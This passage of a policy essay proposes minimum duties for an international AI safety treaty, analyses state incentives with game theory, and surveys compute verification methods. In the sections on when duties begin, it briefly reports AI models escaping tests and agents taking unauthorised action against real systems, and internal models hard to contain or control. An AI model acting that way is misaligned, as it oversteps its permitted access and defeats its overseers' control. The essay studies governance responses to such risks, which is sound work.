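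None of the twenty hosts a frontier developer, and the study leaves out the United States and China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes both in its index of 24 countries. It uses a looser standard, based on whether public evidence shows "relatively stable arrangements", which can include official guidance and testing programmes as well as law. The table compares the two sources.

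| Possible duty | Twenty middle-power jurisdictions | Share of 24 countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Assess serious risks | 16 have a provision; the EU and South Korea bind developers | Nearly half, for risk research and modelling |
| Test models | 16 have a provision; the EU and South Korea bind developers | Under 40 per cent, for red-teaming and audits |
| Report serious incidents | 10 have their own provision; only the EU binds developers | About a quarter |
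| Control deployment | Not counted separately | About a fifth |
| Warn other countries | Not counted separately | Under 30 per cent |

According to the study's abstract, only the EU legally requires model developers to run evaluations, but its detailed findings also include Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act. Either way, a treaty that required such tests would create new law for nearly every member. Most members would have no frontier developer to regulate, so the few governments that host one would have to do the most.

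With so little common law to restate, the first minimum should be short:

> Article 4. The minimum duties of a developer are:
>
> (a) to test whether the model could substantially help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or attack critical computer networks, and whether it resists human control;
>
> (b) to protect the model's weights from theft and isolate tests of the model from outside systems;
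>
> (c) to report serious incidents to a national authority within 72 hours, including any escape by the model from a test, even if it causes no known harm;
>
> (d) to give that authority the test results, and to delay or stop work on the model if the authority orders it.

The three dangers in the first duty can all cross borders, so other states have a legitimate interest in them. The list leaves out bias, privacy, labelling and political content. These can matter just as much to the people affected, but governments disagree about them more, and a state can regulate them in its own market without a treaty.

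Article 4 requires tests without setting a pass mark, because governments have not agreed on one. In the twenty jurisdictions, most rules that call for a safety test do not specify a benchmark or define failure. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, 90 allow self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party; some allow both. Only two call for tests of *human uplift*, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and only four call for tests of whether people can control or stop a system.

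Without a pass mark, a developer could find that its model helps novices make a virus and release the model anyway. The last duty in Article 4 reduces this danger by giving a public authority the results and the power to act on them. This would be a large change, because fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the twenty jurisdictions require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

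A lenient authority could still approve a dangerous model. The treaty could prevent this by banning models with certain capabilities, but national law offers almost no precedent. The study found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 ban a use of AI and 24 ban a capability. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers the capability to carry out cyberattacks. The study excluded defence and national security rules, so there may be relevant bans it did not count. Still, a ban would be hard to include in a first agreement. Members could add one once they agreed on how to measure the capability.

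Existing rules offer a little more precedent on incident reporting. India's cybersecurity agency asks for reports within six hours, and Brazil's courts must report problems with generative AI within 72 hours. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. A deadline of 72 hours would give a developer some time to find out what happened while still letting other countries protect their networks. The duty to report harmless escapes would be new, since none of the twenty jurisdictions has a binding rule on near misses. Reporting them is worthwhile because they can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt.

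Members would need a small office to pass on these warnings, like the Berne Union's original bureau. One candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to the World Internet Conference. The United States would be unlikely to send it warnings about American companies' failures, so a new office in a neutral country would be more realistic.

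### Which models the minimum covers

The duties would be excessive for a small company that trains a spam filter, so the treaty must define the models it covers. Existing laws set different thresholds. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the developer can argue otherwise. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and the model must also be state of the art and could have severe effects. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be in the EU's strictest class but not in South Korea's.

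Of the 17 jurisdictions in the study that define general-purpose AI or a type of it, 15 use a written description of the model or its output rather than a number. Developers can check a number before training starts, but they can argue for a long time about whether a description fits their model.

The International Law Commission decided against listing dangerous activities, partly because new technology would quickly make the list out of date. A threshold for training compute would also go out of date quickly. The treaty could define a *covered model* by its likely capabilities and put the compute threshold in an annex that members could amend more easily than the treaty itself. The definition would then remain valid if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute, though regulators would have more room to disagree about which models it covers.

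### When the duties begin

An author can rely on the Berne Convention when somebody copies, translates or performs her work in another member country. Nobody abroad can infringe the copyright in a manuscript that stays in a drawer, so little is lost if the law applies only once a work is published or used.

AI safety law also often applies only after release, and the delay is much riskier than in copyright. Fewer than a third of the risk-assessment provisions in the twenty jurisdictions apply to a model before its release. The EU's AI Act goes further than most, but its research exemption leaves it unclear whether the Act covers accidents during testing.

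The minimum standards should apply to government testers as well as companies, since a model can also escape from a public laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed test escapes in July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute published a similar account that month, which recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

Some of the most capable models may never be released. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than their released ones, that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A treaty that applied only once a model was released would not cover an internal model, even if the company used it every day to write software and run experiments.

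The start of training is easier to identify, but a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Different duties therefore need different starting points:

> Article 5. The duties to protect weights and report incidents begin when training begins. The developer must complete the tests and give the results to the authority before connecting the model to outside systems, using it in its own work or supplying it to anyone else.

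This article would allow a test on a fully isolated computer before the authority had seen anything, but a test in which the model could browse the internet would have to wait for the first results. Developers would object, correctly, that this slows research. But the delay would affect only covered models, and the incidents in July happened in tests that the developers had expected to stay contained.

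Reporting before release also means disclosing more secrets. Article 14 of the 2001 environmental articles lets a state withhold information that is vital to national security or industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. A government could stretch this to cover nearly everything about a frontier model, so an AI treaty needs a narrower exception:

> Article 6. A member may withhold weights, code, training methods and information vital to its national security. It may not withhold the fact that a serious incident has happened, the kind of danger involved, or what other members need to know to protect themselves.

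The treaty would probably also have to exclude models that armed forces build or operate, as the EU's AI Act and the certification plan do. This is a serious gap, because a government could avoid the minimum standards by moving a company's model into a military programme. Covering military models would close the gap, but then probably none of the states that have them would join.

### One model in three states

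The following example shows how far the draft would reach. Countries A and B have joined the agreement, and country C has not. A has strict rules of its own. B had no AI law before it joined and now requires only the agreement's minimum standards. A company based in B trains a covered model there.

The duties to protect the weights and report incidents begin when training starts. Suppose the model escapes during an early test and copies patient records from a hospital in A. The company has broken its duty to isolate the test and must report the escape to B's authority within 72 hours. B must give A enough information to protect other hospitals. The hospital can sue in B's courts on the same terms as a hospital in B, though this helps only if B's law makes developers liable for such harm. If the agreement copied Berne literally, B would owe A nothing at this point, because nobody has offered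 the model abroad.

The company then fixes the problem, passes B's checks and offers the model in A. A may apply its stricter tests, because its own developers must pass them too. A can demand extra checks only if B has failed to enforce the minimum. A could have refused an unsafe product without any treaty, so the agreement adds little here beyond limiting discrimination.

A tests the model, finds that it gives novices too much help with dangerous viruses, and bans it. The company then uses the model only in B, for its own research and for local customers. A's product law no longer applies, but the minimum standard does, and B's authority must decide whether to let the work continue, giving an outbreak in A the same weight as one in B. A can send its test results and object, but it has no veto. If B's authority accepts the company's assurances, A can then only claim that B has broken the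 agreement. That would be hard to prove, since B can say that it considered the danger to A and judged it small.

Finally, a group in C publishes the model's weights. What the agreement can do depends on how the group got them. If the company sent them to C voluntarily, one more article would apply:

> Article 7. A developer may not transfer the weights of a covered model to anyone in a non-member state unless the recipient accepts the minimum duties. It may publish the weights only if the authority has approved publication after tests with the model's safeguards removed.

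B should have stopped this transfer, and A can hold B responsible if it did not. The test without safeguards is necessary because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. The World Internet Conference more mildly proposes that developers release open models in phases, according to the models' capabilities and the risk of misuse. This would give regulators time to notice a problem, but they still could not recall the weights.

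If the group stole the weights, the company has to report the theft and B has to warn the other members. B may also have broken the agreement by allowing poor security, but it did not promise to prevent every theft. The 2001 environmental articles likewise require a state to make its best efforts to prevent harm, but not to guarantee that it will succeed.

If a developer in C builds an equally dangerous model without help from any member, the agreement does not cover it. A and B can forbid their companies to host the weights or sell services based on them, and they can share what they learn about the model. They cannot make C test the model before release, and they cannot delete the copies people already have.

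## Whether rival states would join and stay in

The hypothetical agreement could not stop a developer in country C, which had not joined. Its value therefore depends on whether the states that host frontier developers, especially the United States and China, would gain enough to join and stay. The examples below use invented gains and losses, in arbitrary units, to show how the incentives in AI safety differ from those in copyright.

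### Why copyright is the easier case

Suppose protecting foreign authors costs a state 3 units, mostly in royalties that its readers pay to foreigners. Protection for its own authors abroad is worth 1 unit while the state imports most of its books, and 8 once it becomes a net exporter. Joining a copyright treaty would leave the importer 2 units worse off and the exporter 5 better off, so the state joins only after its publishing industry has grown. The United States, which did not join the 1886 Berne Convention until 1989, roughly fits this pattern.

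Members can strengthen a state's incentive to join by withholding protection until it does. Copyright suits this approach because a court can protect a French novelist and refuse an American one. The threat was weak against the United States because its publishers could get much of the benefit by publishing in a member country.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, both host frontier developers. Complying with a safety agreement costs each state 3 in testing and delays. Each state's compliance reduces expected harm by 2 in A and by 2 in B, because a dangerous model can hurt people in both. If both comply, each avoids 4 in expected harm at a cost of 3, so each is 1 better off than if neither complied.

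Each state would do better still if only the other complied, since it would avoid 2 in harm and pay nothing. A state that complied alone would pay 3 to avoid 2. Each state is therefore 1 better off not complying, whatever the other does. As a result, both end up with 0, although each would have had 1 if both had complied. Game theorists call this a *prisoners' dilemma*.

A cannot easily withhold the benefit from B. If A's developers protect their models from thieves, B's hospitals are safer too, whether or not B has joined. Economists call this kind of benefit a *public good*. But A can withhold something else, such as access to its market. If losing that access costs B more than 1, B will prefer to comply when A does.

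The table shows what each outcome is worth to a state. The last row describes a different kind of problem, in which one state's efforts are useless without the other's.

| Situation | Both comply | Only the other state complies | Only this state complies | Neither complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade penalty | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Members deny outsiders market access worth 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
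| Harm falls by 4, but only if both comply | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

These figures describe a single decision. If the two states face the choice in the first row every year, A gains 1 each year it cheats undetected, then loses 1 each year after B stops complying too. Cooperation can then last without any trade penalty if B discovers the cheating quickly. If B takes five years to find out, A gains 5 before it starts losing.

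### Who would join first

A threat to withhold market access has no effect until at least one state has joined. In the second row of the table, B should comply if A does, but B loses 1 if it complies alone. The two states could therefore both settle on complying, or just as easily both settle on not complying. This is a *coordination game*, in which each side's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do.

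*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that when states tie trade to a public good and outsiders are free to retaliate, the best result they can hope for is a coordination game. If the trade at stake is worth too little, the problem remains a prisoners' dilemma. William Nordhaus had earlier been more optimistic about a "climate club", a group of countries with a common carbon tax and a tariff on everyone else, but he assumed that all countries would agree in advance not to retaliate against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg think nobody would believe such a promise, since fear of retaliation is the main reason governments keep their tariffs low.

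Retaliation makes joining first riskier. If B answers A's import ban with one of its own that also costs 2, joining alone leaves A at −3. A should then join only if it thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to join too. Without retaliation, anything over 50 per cent would be enough.

States can reduce this risk by agreeing that the treaty will take effect only when enough of them have ratified it. Suppose there are ten states, complying costs each of them 1 more than it saves them at home, and a trade ban between a member and an outsider costs each side 0.25. When six others have joined, the next state would lose 1.75 by joining (1 from compliance and 0.75 from lost trade with the three remaining outsiders) but only 1.5 by staying out. When seven others have joined, it would lose 1.5 by joining and 1.75 by staying out. If the treaty took effect with eight ratifications, no state would have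 to comply until at least seven others did too, and the last two would then want to join.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, banned trade in ozone-damaging CFCs with countries that had not joined, and took effect only after enough countries had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research that found early ratifications caused other countries to follow because of the trade ban. A similar process helped a convention on oil pollution at sea, since coastal states had reason to keep substandard tankers out of their ports. Customs and port officials can inspect a tanker or a canister of CFCs much more easily than an AI model.

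Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the theory in laboratory games. Groups tried to link trade to the public good less often when the link required a large enough majority than when a single player could impose it on everybody, but they were more likely to end up cooperating and did better overall. Students are a poor substitute for rival governments, but the result suggests that a few allies should not impose trade bans before they know who will follow.

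An AI safety agreement could take effect only after both the United States and China ratified it. Neither country would then have to restrain its companies while its main rival stayed out. But either could block the agreement, so other states would have to decide whether a smaller one was worth having.

### When one careless state is enough

In *Why cooperate?*, Scott Barrett sorts global public goods partly by whose efforts determine the result. A single best effort can supply some, others depend on the combined efforts of all states, and others depend on the states that contribute least, the *weakest links*.

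AI safety problems differ in how much cooperation they require. One laboratory could invent a better safeguard and let everyone use it. Incident reporting works better as more states take part, because each state's warnings help the others protect their networks. Keeping dangerous model weights off the internet is a weakest-link problem, since one release is enough to make them available everywhere.

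The last row of the table shows the weakest-link case. Harm falls by 4 in each state if both comply, but does not fall at all if only one does. If A is sure that B will comply, A has no reason to cheat, because it would lose a benefit of 4 to avoid a burden of 3. But if B cheats, A bears that burden and gets nothing, so A should comply only if it thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. Assurance therefore matters more here than punishment. A needs good evidence about what B's laboratories are doing, which a tariff on B's products would not provide.

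The more serious A thinks the danger is, the less it needs to trust B. If joint compliance reduced harm by 30 instead of 4, A should comply even if it thought B only slightly more than 10 per cent likely to do so. Two governments that both took the most extreme risks seriously could cooperate with much less trust than two that considered them exaggerated. Shared research on the dangers could therefore help an agreement even before anyone knew how to inspect a laboratory.

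Additional states make the problem harder. If each other state is 90 per cent likely to comply, and their decisions are independent, A can be 81 per cent confident that two others will both comply, but only 73 per cent confident that three will, which is below the 75 per cent it needs. In a weakest-link problem like this, each additional state that can build a dangerous model is another that might fail to comply. Copyright didn't have this problem, because each new member gave authors another protected market whatever the remaining countries did. Only a few states can build such a model now, but the number will rise if training becomes cheaper.

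The eradication of smallpox shows that countries can solve a weakest-link problem, in which success depends on every country. When the campaign began, the disease killed more than a million people a year, almost all in poor countries. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. According to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, rich countries also gained, because they could stop giving people a costly and dangerous vaccine.

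Even so, the donor countries tried to leave the cost of eradicating smallpox to one another, according to Barrett's research as reported in Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. Rich states might be just as reluctant to pay for an AI regulator in a poorer country that rents out data centres, although they would benefit from the regulator's work.

No government wanted to keep smallpox, whereas a state that lets its developers skip tests may gain a technological lead. If that lead were worth more than 1 in the last row of the table, A would prefer to cheat even when it was certain that B would comply. The states would be back in a prisoners' dilemma, which trust alone would not resolve. Agreement therefore seems most likely on duties that put developers at little competitive disadvantage, such as protecting weights from theft, since a developer gains nothing by letting a rival steal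 its model.

### Why a member might leave

A state can also join and later decide to leave. Suppose B belongs to an agreement that denies outsiders market access worth 2, as in the second row of the table. One of B's companies then takes the lead in AI, which makes delays more costly and raises B's compliance costs from 3 to 5. B now gets −1 by staying and 0 by leaving. Market access would have to be worth more than 3 to keep B in.

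Members of the Berne Convention usually had more reason to stay as their publishing industries grew, because they had more to lose from piracy abroad. Success in AI could instead make an agreement less attractive to the leading state, at least until an accident reminded it why it had joined. There is a precedent in arms control, where the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited.

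The threat of exclusion may also weaken over time. A state that depends on foreign chips has a strong reason to stay in an agreement that supplies them, but a much weaker one once it can make its own. Members could stop sending a departing state warnings about incidents, as Berne members once denied treaty protection to countries that left for the Universal Copyright Convention. But they could not take back the testing methods and technical knowledge the state had already acquired.

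### How long members could tolerate a holdout

The Berne Convention's members could wait a century for the United States to join because its absence cost their authors only American royalties. An AI safety agreement without the United States or China would miss most frontier development, and the missing country's models could harm every member.

The lag of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much time members would have. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores to compare them with the best closed models available to the public. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six.

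If the United States joined the agreement and China did not, an American developer might withhold a model because tests showed it would help attackers too much. By Raschka's figures, a Chinese company could publish the weights of a model with similar general abilities about three months later, and users could remove any safeguards it had.

This estimate could be too short. General benchmarks do not measure dangerous abilities directly, and in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Developers also learn from the leading models, so a follower might slow down if the leaders stopped releasing theirs. The delay would still be months long.

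A few months would help more against some dangers than others. Software companies could use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Three months would do much less against a model that helps people make a new virus, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. Members could therefore tolerate a holdout for some time if the danger is cyberattacks, but hardly at all if it is biological weapons.

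Some duties would remain worthwhile even if a large state never joined. Members would still benefit from each other's incident reports, and better security would make their own models harder to steal. The state's absence would mainly undermine limits on release, which are also the most burdensome duty for a company that wants to keep its lead.

### What a coalition of large markets could do

Supporters of a smaller agreement can reply that companies will follow the rules of the markets they want to sell in. If a developer in a holdout state earns 5 in the members' markets and would pay 3 to comply with their rules, it should comply even if its government objects to the agreement. The EU's AI Act already relies on this incentive.

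Coalition members can use access to their markets to make foreign companies follow rules for the products they sell there. This works less well on a company that earns little in those markets, because it would do better to leave them. Like the AI Act, the coalition's rules would also not cover models that a developer uses only in its home country. The members could demand company-wide security and testing as a condition of selling anything to them, but they would need evidence from laboratories in a country that had not agreed to cooperate, and that country's government could forbid its companies to provide it.

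A coalition might have more power over the supply of chips. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* points out that American laboratories depend on Taiwan for chip manufacturing, South Korea for memory, the Netherlands for the machines that print circuits, and Japan for specialised chemicals. Together, these suppliers could in theory slow an American developer that refused to follow safety rules.

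The supplier countries are unlikely to help enforce safety rules against American companies, because the United States could retaliate by withholding chip designs, software or military support. Most of them have also joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. According to *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026), the State Department had prepared a letter in August 2026 telling 35 countries that they must choose between an American-led AI coalition and Beijing's alternative.

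Even so, a coalition that made products safer for its own citizens would achieve more than any existing agreement does. It would also give its members experience with common tests that the United States or China might later accept.

### Ways around exclusion

Even a large coalition would have trouble keeping outsiders' models out of its market. A market ban takes customers away from a company that sells access to its model, but it has little effect on one that publishes the weights for free. A ban on hosting such a model would reduce legitimate use, but a criminal with a powerful computer would ignore it. The coalition would also have trouble keeping its own models from outsiders, who can download any open-weight model that a member allows its developers to publish.

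Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods, but smugglers can move them through other countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export rules. If he is right on both points, determined buyers can get chips even when the manufacturer obeys the law.

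In August the State Department invited bids for a system to make smuggling harder. Beginning in Panama, the system would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to choose which cargo to inspect, and approved shippers would get faster processing. The department offered up to $50 million, but as of 17 November *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) could not confirm that anyone had won the contract. The system might help with chips that pass through a cooperating port, but smugglers could choose another route.

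Export controls can also encourage the excluded country to replace what it can no longer buy. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) cites a June Associated Press report that American controls had helped China's chipmakers grow faster and weakened Nvidia's position there. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an interest in portraying the controls as a failure. Chinese chips may still be worse than Nvidia's, and the controls may have slowed Chinese AI companies in the meantime. But if Chinese chipmakers catch up, the United States will lose leverage it could have used to bargain over safety.

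A company from outside the agreement can also get in through a subsidiary. Suppose a developer in country C opens an office in member state A, rents a data centre there and asks for the same treatment as A's own companies. If the subsidiary follows the safety rules, foreign ownership alone gives A no reason to refuse. But engineers in C might be able to use the chips remotely or copy the finished weights, so A would have to check who controls the company and who has access to its systems, as well as where it is registered. If one member checked carelessly, outsiders could use that member to reach all the others.

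### Equal treatment and the chip rules

Present policy on AI conflicts with national treatment. American export rules prevent laboratories in China from freely buying advanced chips that laboratories in California can buy. British laboratories can buy them much more easily than Chinese ones, so the rules also conflict with most-favoured-nation treatment. Article 1 of the hypothetical agreement would not change these rules, since it covers only safety duties. Chinese developers would have a right to equal tests in the United States but no right to buy the chips they need to compete there.

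Pax Silica divides countries in a similar way. The United States set it up in December 2025 to protect AI supply chains, including minerals, chips and energy. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that the group was due to reach 24 members by June 2026, and that the European Commission confirmed the group's founding declaration was not legally binding.

Some of the members went further on 15 November and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. News reports differed on the number of signatories. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times, gave the number as nine. The State Department's announcement lists ten: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

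The San Francisco Declaration identifies two kinds of assets to protect. One is sensitive technology, including software, materials and knowledge, whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. The other is infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications systems. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories also want stronger enforcement of national rules that protect these assets. They proposed five working groups to carry out the plan. The declaration does not name China, and according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) it imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

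The State Department says the declaration gives the partners a "common baseline". This sounds like a minimum standard, but it is meant to protect the technology from outsiders rather than to keep the public safe. None of the five groups has testing dangerous models as its stated subject, though the security and resilience group might take it up. IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

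Governments have serious security reasons to treat countries differently. A Chinese company could pass every safety test and still sell its services to the Chinese armed forces. The same chips can train a medical model or a system for finding weaknesses in an enemy's power grid, and the seller loses control of them after delivery. A state that depends on a rival for minerals or chips also risks losing access to them in a crisis. The Berne Convention did not raise these problems, because a government could protect the copyright in an enemy's novels without making the enemy stronger.

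China's government responded by repeating its objection to exclusive groups. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that uses security as a pretext to blockade the supply chain. It also argues that separate supply chains would raise costs and deprive companies elsewhere of the Chinese market, and that a handful of countries should not decide who may take part in governing AI.

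The warning about costs is reasonable, and some Europeans share the wider suspicion of American motives. Tao cites a Euronews report that France had called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe". But the Chinese objection does not resolve the military concern, which China could address only by showing where the chips go and what its laboratories do with them. That would require more openness than either government has offered so far.

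Safer behaviour would not lift the present controls, which is their most damaging feature for an AI safety agreement. In the earlier example, B complied because doing so could restore its market access. If China expects to remain excluded however carefully its developers test their models, exclusion gives it no reason to test them. The United States used trade pressure more effectively in the 1990s, when China could avoid tariffs by improving its copyright protection.

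The United States and China could separate military concerns from safety. The United States would keep its controls on the most advanced chips, while members of the safety agreement would open their markets to Chinese models that met the minimum standards. Whether this would persuade China to join and stay in would depend on how much its developers could earn in those markets and whether Beijing believed the offer would last.

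Other countries have not yet had to choose between safety cooperation and the American group. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration less than two months after supporting the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing. Britain and Japan signed the declaration within a week of the Paris Call. These countries could help connect the two efforts, for example by asking Pax Silica's members to adopt common safety tests. But if the United States insisted that its partners have no AI agreements with China, they would have to give up either their place in the American supply chain or a safety agreement that included China.

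## Whether breaches could be detected and the standards kept current

If the United States and China both joined an AI safety agreement, each would want to know whether the other was complying. Members of the Berne Convention have rarely had to check on each other, because authors and publishers look for copyright breaches themselves and sue over them.

### Who notices a breach

Suppose a printer in B, the lax state in the earlier examples, reissues a French novel without permission. The printer earns money only by putting the book on sale, so the author's publisher can buy a copy, which proves most of the case. The author has a reason to sue because she has lost royalties. The French government needs no inspectors in B and may never hear of the dispute. Songwriters can't visit every bar that plays their music, but licensing societies monitor bars on their behalf and collect the fees.

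Suppose an AI company in B skips a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons. Nobody has lost anything yet. The people the test protects live all over the world and don't know the company skipped it. The evidence is on the company's own computers, and customers can't tell a tested model from an untested one. If the company uses the model only internally, outsiders may not know it exists.

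Regulators may not hear about a problem even after a model has caused harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses two cases from 2026, one involving RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language, and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may partly explain this, so the company may not have broken any rule, but the AI Office still depended on OpenAI to report the incidents.

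### Whether victims could take the author's place

Article 2 of the hypothetical agreement would let people harmed abroad sue on the same terms as residents, as the Nordic pollution convention does. This could supply the missing plaintiff in cases of ordinary harm. If an escaped model copied the patient records of a hospital in state A, the hospital would know it had been harmed and roughly what the breach had cost. A court in B could also order the developer to hand over its test logs, which might reveal a breach that B's regulator had missed.

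Liability gives a much weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe. In an invented example, a company worth $1 trillion has a new model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that would do $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A $5 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be worth buying for the public but not for the shareholders. Compulsory insurance could help a little, since insurers would charge careless developers more, but no insurer could pay out $20 trillion either.

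The victims would also struggle to prove their case, because they would have to show that a particular model helped the attacker and that the attacker would have failed without it. The developer could reply that a criminal caused the harm. If a government laboratory had built the model, immunity rules might prevent foreigners from suing at all. Any judgment would also come years after the deaths that the agreement was meant to prevent.

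The agreement could let foreigners object before any harm occurs, as a Swede can object to a Norwegian paper mill. But neighbours can see a mill, while someone objecting to an AI model would first have to find out what the company was planning. States would have to do most of the checking that authors do under the Berne Convention.

### What states would need to establish

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often mix up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks inside states that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Under arms control treaties, states check each other's compliance with agreed limits, sometimes through intrusive inspections and sometimes from a distance, as with sensors that detect nuclear tests.

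An AI safety agreement would need some of each, because it would cover both what companies do and whether rival governments supervise them. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament centre in Sweden, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. An agreement between only the United States and China might start without a body like the IAEA. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 compliance mechanisms in arms control agreements and found that in 58 of the 61 bilateral ones, the parties inspected each other. It recommends starting with direct government oversight of laboratories while building an international inspectorate for later.

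*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer's declarations are accurate, including those about the model's properties, and that the declared work follows the rules. They must also establish that known data centres are not used for any other large-scale AI work and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so its methods would not affect small companies.

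### What the methods show and how ready they are

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to being used. The table uses those ratings for the first four methods and the work of Baker and colleagues for the last. The row on regulators is based on the comparison with aviation.

| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | Readiness |
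|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns advanced chips and where they should be | A country's total computing power | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | The site's equipment and security | Possible now, if the host allows it |
| Records of training runs | How a developer trained a model and how much computation it used | Data, code and weights, unless inspectors can check them confidentially | Needs research |
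| Meters inside chips | How much computation each chip has done | The pace of a developer's work | Needs research, then years to spread |
| Audit of a national regulator | Whether a state enforces its own law | The regulator's files, including some company secrets | The method exists, but few AI regulators do |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any breach that staff know about | Whatever the staff reveal | Could start soon |

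A *chip registry* gives every advanced chip a number and tracks the chip from the factory to its destruction. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested exploring one. It is feasible because few factories can make such chips. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen as of 2023. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

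A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. Neither the registry nor the timing test reveals what the chip is doing.

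According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could begin immediately by counting chips in data centres and installing cameras. The difficulty is getting permission. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how, in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about other things, and that summer they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal but banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. AI negotiators might also have to limit the first agreement to duties that other states can check.

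*Records of training runs* would reveal much more. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, together with a list of the data it used. An inspector repeats a short part of the training from one copy and checks whether it produces the next. To keep the weights secret, the two states would need a computer that both trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

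Two recent projects look for evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own records. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies whether the electric current measured on an Nvidia H200 chip matches the work its owner has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so that both sides could check it later. Ansari reports that software using similar methods identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic when operators cooperated, but nobody had systematically tested it against an operator who wanted to hide the training.

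*Meters inside chips* would count the computation more directly. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If a treaty were signed today, the meters might therefore not be widely enough installed for five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device in under two years and attach it to existing chips. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are also the least mature.

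An *audit of a national regulator* keeps foreign inspectors further from the models. Auditors could ask how many inspections the regulator had carried out, whether its staff could understand the results, and what it did when a model failed. This would require a regulator that checks companies' claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's 2025 law on frontier AI as relying on companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving public bodies power to verify what they say. An audit could expose a lazy or underfunded regulator. It would probably miss a breach that the government and the company both wanted to conceal, and in AI, unlike in civil aviation, they may both want to get ahead of a rival.

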